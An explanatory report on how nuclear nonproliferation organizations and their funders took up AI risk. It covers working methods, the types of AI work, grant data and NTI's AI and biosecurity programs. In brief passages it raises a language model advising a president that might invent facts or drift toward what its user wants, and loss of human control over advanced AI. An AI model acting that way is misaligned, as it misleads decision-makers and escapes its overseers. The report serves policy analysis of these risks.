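# How nuclear nonproliferation think tanks and NGOs took on AI risk

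## What nuclear nonproliferation organizations do, and what AI risk means to them

Nuclear nonproliferation organizations are private research institutes, membership societies and campaign groups that work to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. They have no formal power over nuclear weapons and rely largely on grants and donations. Some are tiny. The Pugwash Conferences, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, had three full-time staff across four offices, according to the group's own history in the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, last updated in 2003. Since about 2018, many of these organizations have opened programs on artificial intelligence (AI).

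Nonproliferation is the work of stopping nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from spreading to more states or groups. Under its central treaty, the 1968 Treaty on the Nonproliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-armed members to work toward disarmament. Arms control means the agreements and practices that limit the weapons states already have, or how states may use them. New START, an arms control treaty, held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Both kinds of agreement need verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or remote observation that a party is complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for civilian nuclear material through a system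 of accounting and inspection called safeguards.

The oldest groups came out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that keeps the Doomsday Clock, began the same year. In 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries, on both sides of the Cold War, met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash and began the conferences named after it. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) describes how scientists gave technical support to public campaigns against nuclear testing and missile defense over the next three decades. The Arms Control Association in Washington and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) both date from those years. When the Cold War ended, many activists turned away from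 the issue. Attention moved to the security of weapons and nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, the concern that led to newer groups such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

### Four working methods

Governments disclose little about their nuclear forces, so much of what the public knows comes from outside estimates. Since 1987 the Bulletin has run a column called the Nuclear Notebook, which estimates each country's arsenal from satellite photographs and other open sources. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) is a recent installment. The same team keeps a running world total for the Federation of American Scientists, and its *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the total at roughly 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. SIPRI summarizes the team's figures in its yearbook tables, and *Russia's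 Nuclear Weapons*, by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, relies on the Federation for its count of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. Matching numbers in these sources therefore come from a single team's estimate.

Independent technical analysis can also uncover new facts. In June 2021 analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California spotted 119 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in northwestern China, on commercial satellite images. A month later the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field near Hami. Its *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* describes dome shelters over at least 14 silos and soil cleared for 19 more, and estimates from the grid-like layout that there would be about 110 in all. According to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021),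 the US secretary of state voiced concern, the head of US Strategic Command spoke of a "strategic breakout", and Republicans in Congress called for faster modernization of the American arsenal. The Federation presumably did not want that last response, since it works to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. The images could not show whether China meant to put a missile in every silo.

Some organizations arrange talks between people from countries whose governments barely speak to each other. In Track II dialogue, experts and former officials from different countries meet unofficially in the hope of informing their governments. Practitioners call the talks Track 1.5 when serving officials join. Participants in Pugwash meetings attend as private individuals.

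The standard example concerns missile defense. In the 1960s American scientists came to believe that anti-ballistic missiles, interceptors that shoot down incoming warheads, would make both superpowers less safe. An opponent facing a good defense would build more warheads to overwhelm it. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defenses would then face only a weakened counterattack. According to Rani's case study for the Effective Altruism Forum, which draws heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, the Americans made this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of Pugwash contacts. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply skeptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Soviet participants had connections to the political leadership, and in 1972 the two governments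 signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites.

It is uncertain how much the scientists mattered at the last step. Little evidence survives of the advice Soviet leaders received. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders had already lost faith in the technology, in which case they lost little by giving it up and would have signed anyway. A commenter writing a doctorate on arms control agreements objected that a case chosen for its success is a poor guide to ordinary dialogues. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much the best ones can achieve. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note more generally that many of the relevant papers are still secret, and that the influence of an informal channel is hard to trace even with good archives.

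Briefings of officials and legislators are easier to count. In the fall of 2020 the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction, a network based at Princeton University, asked Congress to support an extension of New START and to remove from a defense bill $10 million for preparations to resume nuclear testing. Its members, about 250 at the time, contacted Congress some 400 times by email, telephone and online meetings with staff. The organizers chose to give talks mostly at universities in the states or districts of members of the armed services committees, which handle nuclear weapons budgets. Both requests succeeded. But Mian and colleagues, who co-founded the coalition, describe its effort as a small part of a larger mobilization, and the number of contacts doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

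Training young specialists is the slowest of the four methods. No academic discipline covers all the technical, diplomatic and ethical questions in nuclear policy, and people learn it on the job. The coalition's one-year Next-Generation Fellowship therefore pairs early-career scientists with senior mentors, who teach them nuclear policy and public advocacy through practice. Its first class had four fellows.

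### Four kinds of AI work

None of these methods is unique to nuclear work, and some nuclear specialists think their experience can help with AI. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the London-based European Leadership Network, Jones (2025) argues that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, strengthen cyberattacks and set off a new arms race, all problems familiar to nuclear experts. Jones grants that AI lacks both the state control and the reliable verification tools that nuclear governance depends on, but sees this as a reason to get involved.

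Participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 were more skeptical of the parallel. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks attended, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records their doubt that anyone could build a full counterpart of the nuclear nonproliferation regime for AI. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gave one reason in a background paper. Inspectors have a working figure for how much enriched uranium or plutonium is significant for a weapon. No one has such a figure for compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems, because data, training methods and design also affect how dangerous a system is.

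The participants also complained that debate makes no progress when people treat "AI" as a single thing. Nuclear organizations use "AI risk" to refer to at least four kinds of work.

AI in nuclear forces covers the risks of using AI in early warning, targeting, or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. In the roundtable's other background paper, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides command and control into situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, force management (logistics, maintenance, readiness) and force direction (issuing orders). The danger varies enormously across these functions. A program that predicts when a part will wear out is similar to civilian maintenance software. The other extreme is something like Perimetr,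 a semi-automated Soviet system that, once active and under certain conditions, would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. According to SIPRI, there is growing uncertainty about how far states are now building AI into NC3.

A separate worry is that AI could help people make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The field calls the biological part AIxBio. NTI's *AI & Tech*, the web page for its work on emerging technology, cites an April 2025 exercise in which AI outperformed 94 percent of PhD-level virologists. Long expects AI to help much less with nuclear weapons, since a program that helps with design needs data from past nuclear tests. States with long test records would gain most, and he sees little effect on the spread of the bomb. He sees a possible exception in China, which has money and computers but has run fewer tests.

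Risks from advanced AI itself, which don't require a weapon, include loss of human control over highly capable systems and races between states or companies to build them. Panda raises a problem of this sort when he asks how anyone would know that such a system had been built. The whole world knew about the bomb after Hiroshima. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts still disagreed over what they meant. A breakthrough inside a company's data center might leave no trace that an outsider could collect.

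Finally, AI as a tool means using AI to detect proliferation, verify treaties or warn of danger. For instance, software could go through satellite images before an analyst does. NTI lists among its activities using agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to measure nuclear and biological risk in real time.

These kinds of work call for different people. For example, American early warning already relies on largely automated processing of infrared and radar data, and one proposal would add a model that combines those signals with records of earlier launches and intelligence on an adversary's readiness. Long thinks the danger of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the danger in the present system, while others at the roundtable thought this kind of AI might make an accident more likely. A specialist in NC3 can explain who receives the alert, what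 cross-checks follow and how a president might react, but has no special knowledge of how the model fails. Participants described current models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. The launch records also contain no real nuclear missile attack, so a high score on old data is weak evidence of how the model would handle one. Judging that risk takes someone who tests AI systems for a living, who may know nothing about command arrangements.

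The gap is wider with a language model. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it in stages, first with the same pages on a tablet, then with links to databases, and then with a program that recommends courses of action and gives the arguments for and against them. Nuclear specialists know the binder and the people who would use it, but it takes people who study language models to assess whether the program might invent a fact or drift toward the answer its user seems to want.

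Nuclear specialists generally contribute most on AI in nuclear forces and on AI as a tool. An image-search tool, for example, needs an engineer and an analyst who can recognize a half-built silo. Work on AI-aided biological or chemical weapons needs a virologist or a chemist. Loss of control is mainly a problem for machine-learning researchers, though people who have negotiated with rivals may have something to add on races between states.

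### Four questions for every organization

Asking whether an organization has "taken up AI" therefore gets a nearly useless answer. Four narrower questions do better.

- Who does the work? People may have moved across from nuclear projects, or the organization may have hired AI or biology specialists.
- Who pays? A project grant, money for a stated task and period, can end and take the program with it. Core funding, which an organization may spend as it sees fit, suggests that the leadership itself chose AI over something else.
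- Which of the four kinds of AI work is it?
- Which contacts carried over? An organization may have spent decades winning the trust of legislators, military officers and foreign counterparts on nuclear matters, and the same people may or may not listen to it on AI.

In its report on the February 2026 roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists names Yong-Bee Lim of its Global Risk program as the project's leader and thanks two members of its nuclear team and an AI policy specialist. Nuclear scholars from other institutions wrote both background papers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the project. Most of the discussion was about AI in nuclear forces. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Donald Bacon gave their views, but it is unclear from the report whether the Federation knew them from its nuclear work.

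Most announcements give far less information. NTI's page lists aims and projects, such as FutureSafe, an early warning system for new technologies, but doesn't mention staff, a budget or a funder. Such a page takes almost no effort to make, since an organization can use it to relabel work it was already doing or to announce a program it doesn't yet have the money to run.

Pressure to show impact may also give nonproliferation organizations a reason to look active on a new subject such as AI, apart from what the work achieves. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco 2025) drew on more than 40 interviews with campaigners, scholars and funders, and found little agreement on what counts as impact. Some interviewees pointed to a treaty, others to a conference talk or being included in discussions. Geoffrey Wiseman, a former grant officer, recalled that funders once accepted a publication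 as a sign of impact but now usually ask for more. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations left the nuclear field altogether for lack of measurable progress.

Tax returns, staff lists and publications give better evidence of an organization's commitment to AI work. American nonprofits file public tax returns that show their total spending, largest programs and best-paid staff. The returns appear late and lump many activities together, but a program that takes up a substantial share of the budget will usually show up in them. If someone has kept old staff lists, comparing them with the current one shows whether the people on the AI program used to work on missiles or arrived last year from a computer science department. Publications show which kind of AI work an organization does and whether it keeps doing it. A single report may come from one grant and a few outside authors, but several years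 of papers by an organization's own staff are much harder to produce for show.

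## How nuclear philanthropy shrank and AI grants arrived

The MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago grant-maker, was for decades one of the two largest private funders of nuclear policy work. It set up a program on international peace and security in 1984 and gave $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, according to its own *Nuclear Challenges*. A last program built on that work with $100 million between 2015 and 2020, after which the foundation left the field.

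### Why MacArthur left

Julia Stasch, who became MacArthur's president in 2014, began winding down 13 areas of work to concentrate on four "Big Bets", time-limited programs meant to transform a field. The nuclear bet concerned highly enriched uranium and plutonium, materials used to make nuclear bombs. MacArthur wanted stronger nuclear institutions and agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on these materials by 2030.

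ORS Impact, a Seattle evaluation firm, studied the results in 2020. It credited the grantees with making sound policy proposals, contributing to small cuts in the production and storage of nuclear material, and helping to keep rival governments talking. But it saw no "line-of-sight" from the grants to either goal. The foundation decided at the end of 2020 to end the program, and grantees heard by email in February 2021.

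Several of them thought the test unfair. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy in *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* that people had been trying to end production of these materials since the 1960s, so a deadline of five or ten years was unrealistic. The Arms Control Association, in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, found it "puzzling" that the board hadn't moved the money to other nuclear work with nearer goals. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, went further in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, arguing that big problems need steady management and that every year without a terrible outcome is a success for the funders. That standard is easier on grantees than MacArthur's, and perhaps too easy. Most years pass without nuclear war whatever foundations do, so a funder using it could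 hardly tell if its grants were failing.

Joan Rohlfing, president of NTI at the time, thought personnel changes mattered too. John Palfrey had replaced Stasch in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear program for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares Fund, a smaller grant-maker focused on nuclear weapons. According to Rohlfing, nobody was left inside the foundation to argue for the program.

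The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field slowly, spending $30 million on a closing program it called the capstone. It made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and, according to *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, scheduled the last payments for the end of 2023. The first $21.3 million it announced went to four themes, none of them AI, and to final grants for earlier recipients. The largest part, $9.6 million, went to keep established organizations going, among them NTI, the Bulletin, the Carnegie Endowment and Stimson. Another $4.2 million went to research that challenges deterrence theory, $2.7 million to bringing underrepresented groups into the field, and $2.2 million to nuclear power and climate change. The final grants made up the remaining $2.6 million.

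Grantees described the damage differently to different audiences. In July 2021 Tierney, who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" and called his center one of MacArthur's larger beneficiaries. After the program closed, he told Inside Philanthropy that the center was "very stable". Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin, called the exit disruptive but was grateful for three years' warning. MacArthur's money had been unusually convenient, since much of it was core funding and Tierney's center didn't have to reapply every year.

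### How much money disappeared

Estimates of MacArthur's share of nuclear philanthropy range from about a third to well over half. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives 32 percent, or about $15 million of $47 million a year. It uses 2014 to 2020 data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grant-makers that Alexandra Toma then directed. Rohlfing has cited MacArthur's own estimate of about 45 percent. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, a 2022 opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, gives nearly 60 percent, based on the previous year.

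Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of year. The Funders Group and Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on grants, keep a public database called the Peace and Security Funding Map. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, reproduces the database's yearly totals. The last column below divides Toma's average of $15 million by each total.

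| Year | Nuclear grants, all funders | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | 33% |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | 21% |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | 18% |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | 30% |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | 45% |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | 55% |

The 2020 row exactly matches the figure Rohlfing cited, and the 2021 row comes close to the Chronicle's. This may be partly luck, because MacArthur didn't give exactly $15 million every year. Still, MacArthur appears to have provided a fifth of the field's funding or half of it, depending on which year's total is used.

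The totals for 2016 to 2020 average about $57 million a year, well above Toma's $47 million. Both figures can be right only if funding was around $22 million a year in 2014 and 2015, or if the database changed between the two readings. Foundations often commit several years' money at once, and a database that records all of it in the first year will show peaks like the one in 2018. The *Peace and Security Funding Index*, from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, covers public charities as well as private foundations, so it may also count some money twice. For example, Ploughshares received MacArthur money and makes grants of its own.

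Even with those doubts, the table shows that the total fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, while MacArthur was still making grants, so its departure can't have caused that fall. The decline began much earlier. In *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025), Andreas Persbo and Conor Seyle cite a count by a former MacArthur vice president, who found that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew in the following decade. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organization that is itself a nuclear funder, blame the nuclear community as well as the donors, saying its members competed for the remaining money and did little to adapt.

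The newest total in the series is for 2021, too early to show what happened once MacArthur's payments ended. Later figures are only forecasts. For instance, the median forecast on Metaculus' *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022) was $17.6 million, but only six people had contributed, and the forecast gave a 50% chance that the total would fall outside the range of $7 million to $39 million.

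Toma expected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, the difference between MacArthur's $15 million and the roughly $10 million a year that a newcomer, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, which describes the $2,000 grant that paid for her paper, had put the gap at over $7 million. Both estimates were smaller than press coverage of the exit had suggested, but they depended on Longview carrying out its plan and did not account for the difference between flexible money and project grants.

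Toma predicted with "very high confidence" a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She did not say how many jobs were at risk, and she was writing to persuade other funders to step in. She also argued that a single loyal donor kept some organizations on "philanthropic life-support" and that a few of them ought to merge or close.

### Who stayed and who came

Carnegie Corporation of New York, which recently renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, became the largest remaining private funder of work to reduce nuclear dangers. It is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. By its own count, the foundation has given about $180 million to this work since 1983, well under half of what MacArthur gave in less time.

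Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, hired Carl Robichaud, who had led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade. He manages its nuclear fund with Matthew Gentzel, who has worked as a policy researcher with OpenAI and for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* lists research on how new military technology affects nuclear deterrence as a priority, "with particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection". The fund also supports arms control research, Track II dialogue and training.

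Founders Pledge, whose members are mostly entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity, funds nuclear and AI work through one program on global catastrophic risks. Donors contributed $10.8 million to it in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. A $400,000 grant went to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute for a project on how to end a nuclear war. Other grants supported an AI journalism center and a Track II dialogue on AI governance in Northeast Asia. The Arms Control Negotiation Academy, which trains negotiators, received money to add AI to its curriculum. The $10.8 million therefore can't all be counted as nuclear funding, and the published summary doesn't break it down by subject.

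Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety. Toma named it and Carnegie as the sources of much of the money for work on emerging technologies. Its nuclear giving was small when MacArthur was leaving the field. *What will be the total size of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants* (havlickova.blanka, 2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict that year's nuclear grants. They expected $1.83 million, but the total was about $505,000. The Future of Life Institute, which also funds AI safety, gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists.

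In April 2025 several of the nuclear funders formed a consortium. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million, with up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie and the rest from Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie circulates applications to the members, who each decide what to fund and can match one another's contributions to a project. Louise Richardson, Carnegie's president, said she hoped to attract both traditional peace donors and funders worried about existential threats and emerging technologies.

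In *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on the launch as the time "this field was revitalized". The money was modest for that. Spread over two years, $10.2 million is about a third of what MacArthur used to give. The first call drew nearly 500 applications, and Longview reports that the members found over $68 million worth of promising proposals. They funded $5.4 million, or about 8 percent. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body whose concerns include military uses of AI, joined in January 2026. Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today's Nuclear Risks* describes a second call, with grants of up to $1 million and a deadline of May 29, 2026.

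### The federal cuts of 2025

The federal government was cutting back during the same months. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025), an April newsletter, describes layoffs at the Department of Energy and the withdrawal of federal grants from outside researchers. The State Department also proposed merging its nonproliferation and arms control bureaus. In July it laid off roughly 1,350 people across the department. The reorganization eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025). The Association doesn't say how many nonproliferation staff were laid off or how much grant money was lost.

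The Association takes no US government money, so the cuts didn't directly affect its budget. Other groups were more exposed. Persbo and Seyle recall that many organizations turned to governments for support when foundations withdrew in the 2000s. The layoffs also removed some of the officials whom nongovernmental experts used to brief, so even organizations that kept their grants could lose part of their audience.

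### Counting the AI grants

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists 20 grants, with the amount and a one-sentence purpose for each. Two of them mention AI, and together they make up about 10 percent of the money. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, received $400,000 for the AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a training program. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organization, received $450,000 to simulate how crises escalate and test ways to calm them, using many AI agents at once.

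But the accelerator exists because AI may change nuclear policy, while the simulation would use AI to study an old problem, how crises escalate. A measure of Carnegie's spending on the dangers of AI should exclude the simulation, which lowers the share to 5 percent.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) covers an earlier round, from October 2025, that was open only to projects on emerging technologies such as AI, cyber and quantum. Only one of the seven grants mentions AI in its stated purpose. That $500,000 grant went to the Arms Control Association and two partners for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. Two others concern outer space. The remaining four, worth $500,000 each, refer to "emerging" technologies without specifying which. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, is studying threats to mobile nuclear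 launchers and submarines. That work could easily involve AI, since software that searches sensor data might help find the launchers and submarines, but how much is unclear from the list.

| What counts as AI | January 2026 | October 2025 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI named as the subject | $0.40 million (5%) | $0.50 million (16%) | $0.90 million (8%) |
| AI named in any role | $0.85 million (10%) | $0.50 million (16%) | $1.35 million (12%) |
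| Also unspecified "emerging" technologies | $0.85 million (10%) | $2.50 million (78%) | $3.35 million (29%) |
| Also space | $1.60 million (19%) | $3.21 million (100%) | $4.81 million (42%) |

The second row is the fairest short answer, though it is probably a little low because some of the unspecified projects must deal with AI. The last row is too broad to measure AI work, since it includes a study of warheads in orbit, which has no obvious connection to AI.

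Adding up grant announcements can also count the same money twice. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects worth $5.44 million and came out on the same day as the $8.2 million list. Eight of the projects appear on both lists, because Carnegie paid roughly $3 million of the consortium's total. The two totals add up to $13.6 million, but the lists cover about $10.7 million once the overlap is removed. The October grants also overlap with the board-approved grants that Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) listed the month before.

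### Whether AI money replaced nuclear money

Several nuclear organizations opened AI programs, but the dates don't fit well with the idea that AI grants replaced MacArthur's nuclear funding. Carnegie and Open Philanthropy were already funding work on emerging technologies in June 2022, when MacArthur was still choosing its last grantees. Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave less money for that work, because the remaining funders would have to choose between new topics and keeping old organizations alive. Carnegie opened its technology-only call in January 2025, a year after MacArthur's last scheduled payments.

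The AI grants were too small to replace MacArthur's funding. Carnegie gave $1.35 million over two rounds to projects that mention AI, and the Future of Life Institute gave $1.5 million. The $2.85 million total is less than a fifth of what MacArthur gave in an average year, and the one October grant it includes is spread over two years. These grants could still matter a great deal to a small recipient. A $500,000 grant over two years can pay for a couple of analysts to work on AI, even after partners take their share.

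Carnegie was using a nuclear budget to ask nuclear groups for work on AI. If the $3.2 million would otherwise have gone to an open competition, the technology round displaced other nuclear work, because a group that wanted to study, say, diplomacy with Iran was excluded. There is some evidence of this steering, but it was limited. At the meeting where it approved the technology grants, Carnegie's board also gave NTI $1 million in core support for its nuclear program and the Bulletin $825,000 for general support. In the consortium's first round, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) set out five subjects, and AI was one example under the first. Applicants could ignore it, and most of the winners evidently did. Apart from the crisis simulation, no purpose or project title among the 12 mentions AI, though one refers to emerging technologies.

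The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, funded a nuclear organization with money meant for AI. It presumably wouldn't have spent that sum on warhead counts, so the grant took nothing away from nuclear philanthropy, though it may have taken up the time of the recipient's staff. Longview and Founders Pledge are harder to place because they are interested in both fields. At Founders Pledge, concern about AI may even bring money to nuclear work. One of its donors, Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, says he gave because of the rise of advanced AI and growing tension between states. The program he supports gave $250,000 toward a dialogue between the United States, Russia and China that covers nuclear weapons.

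These records don't show what each organization would have done without the AI grant, which is the comparison needed to settle the question. A list of winners doesn't show whether a group had first applied for nuclear money and been turned down, or whether a director hired someone new for an AI project or reassigned an experienced missile analyst. A purpose line also describes only what a group promised before the work started, and it is written by people who know what the funder asked for.

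## The Nuclear Threat Initiative

Former US senator Sam Nunn and media owner Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001. It works on biological as well as nuclear threats, and it had studied AI for about six years before starting a separate AI program in 2025.

### An early paper on AI in nuclear weapons

Jill Hruby became NTI's first Sam Nunn Distinguished Fellow in November 2018. She had been director of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. During her fellowship year she began *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*. Her co-author, Nina Miller, was an NTI intern in 2019 and later went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a doctorate in security studies. Hruby started the paper about two years before MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field, so it can't have been a response to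 that loss.

According to NTI, Hruby and Miller concluded that AI in nuclear weapon systems is neither all good nor all bad, and that each use should be judged individually and in its political context. Austin Long's 2026 paper, which sorts command and control by function, takes the same approach. Hruby and Miller thought AI would inevitably enter these systems because states were modernizing their arsenals while military AI was developing, and they wanted governments to start managing the risks early. They also noted that AI seemed to be arriving more slowly in nuclear forces than elsewhere in the military, "or perhaps more covertly". Caution would leave time to agree on limits, but if the armed forces are being secretive, limits may come too late without outsiders knowing.

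In July 2021 the Senate confirmed Hruby as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads. While in that post she spoke at an NTI board dinner on AI and, according to NTI, called the recent growth in AI's capabilities "mindboggling". NTI has not claimed that her paper influenced what she did in office.

### Biosecurity specialists and AI

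NTI's biosecurity program, NTI | bio, took up a different danger, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Jaime Yassif, who led this work, had run the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where she managed about $40 million in grants, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jaime Yassif* profile. She joined NTI in 2019 as a senior director and later became the program's vice president, according to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. Another recruit had led President Biden's review of the country's preparedness for biological threats while at the National Security Council. Both had worked on biosecurity before they took up AI, and there is no sign that NTI retrained nuclear analysts for the job.

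The 2025 Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of ministers, officers and diplomats, included a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. In the scenario, an extremist group used AI tools to engineer a highly transmissible virus that caused a devastating pandemic. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) says the participants judged such misuse a plausible near-term risk. This is weak evidence about how likely such an attack is, because the organizers had written the attack and its success into the scenario. Exercises of this kind are better at finding gaps, such as an agency that nobody knew was responsible.

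The participants then wrote recommendations for more funding for research on guardrails (technical and legal limits on dangerous uses), national AI safety institutes with a focus on biosecurity, wider sharing of good practice, and the use of AI to prepare for pandemics. NTI worked with partners to promote these ideas and scheduled the release of a report with a similar title, *Safeguarding AIxBio Capabilities to Prevent Global Catastrophe*, for December 3. NTI has not named a government or company that changed its policy as a result of the exercise.

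NTI also set up the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together people from AI companies, universities, governments and security organizations on these risks. In June 2025 the Forum issued a statement calling for international action on guardrails. Signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. NTI presented the statement in August at meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans these weapons. The well-known signatories may draw some attention to the statement, but it contains no commitments.

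More recently, NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, started a technical working group through the Forum on how to evaluate what AI systems can do in biology. According to a notice in NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe*, the members work for American, British, Chinese and EU organizations that build or run such evaluations. SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, provides technical advice.

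This group is promising because the testers in it could adopt common practices without waiting for a treaty. A model's score on a biology test depends on how the testers phrase the questions, what tools they let the model use and which human experts they compare it with, so two laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. Common practices would let officials in one country understand a result from another. The notice does not include any results yet.

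In 2025 the program also began a pilot project that uses AI to search public information for signs of illicit weapons work, which could help with a treaty that has no inspectorate. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would use AI to help uphold the ban. NTI welcomed this as an approach it had long supported, but did not claim the idea as its own.

Yassif stepped down at the end of 2025 and now advises the program as a consultant, according to a copy of her staff page on the online reference site Longterm Wiki. Her successor, Jake Jordan, is also a biosecurity specialist. He worked at NTI from 2018 to 2020 and, according to an NTI interview with him, returned in March 2026.

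### FutureSafe

In early 2025 NTI launched FutureSafe, a program on AI and other emerging technologies. It was meant to study how these technologies affect nuclear security, consider AI's place in modernizing nuclear weapons, and encourage new tools for detecting proliferation and verifying agreements. The launch announcement also lists the biosecurity program's AI work as part of FutureSafe, although that work has its own staff and budget.

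Dimitri Kusnezov, the program's head, was under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security until January 10, 2025. On January 30, he gave the closing remarks at a meeting of NTI's Science and Technology Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts, and said that surprises might come from "the blending of different technologies".

Kusnezov was an outside hire, but he already knew nuclear weapons and NTI's chief executive, Ernest Moniz. He had taught theoretical physics at Yale for more than a decade. At the Energy Department he had been chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration, director of its advanced simulation and computing program, and later deputy under secretary for AI and technology. Moniz, a former energy secretary who led NTI from 2017 to 2025, said he had worked closely with Kusnezov at the department.

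Joan Rohlfing, who had been on NTI's staff since its founding and its president since 2010, left in June 2025 to start a company with her son that will use AI to reduce nuclear risk. Others in the field had brought AI into the organizations where they already worked. Rohlfing kept some ties with NTI and helped lead its delegation to Beijing that October.

FutureSafe published its first report, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It drew on interviews with 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. At least two of the five authors came from NTI's nuclear program. Isabelle Williams joined NTI in 2007 and ran semi-official talks on the Nonproliferation Treaty, according to NTI's *Isabelle Williams* profile. Patricia Jaworek interned in NTI's nuclear policy program before becoming a program officer there.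 Kusnezov isn't an author, but he is thanked in the acknowledgments for support and guidance.

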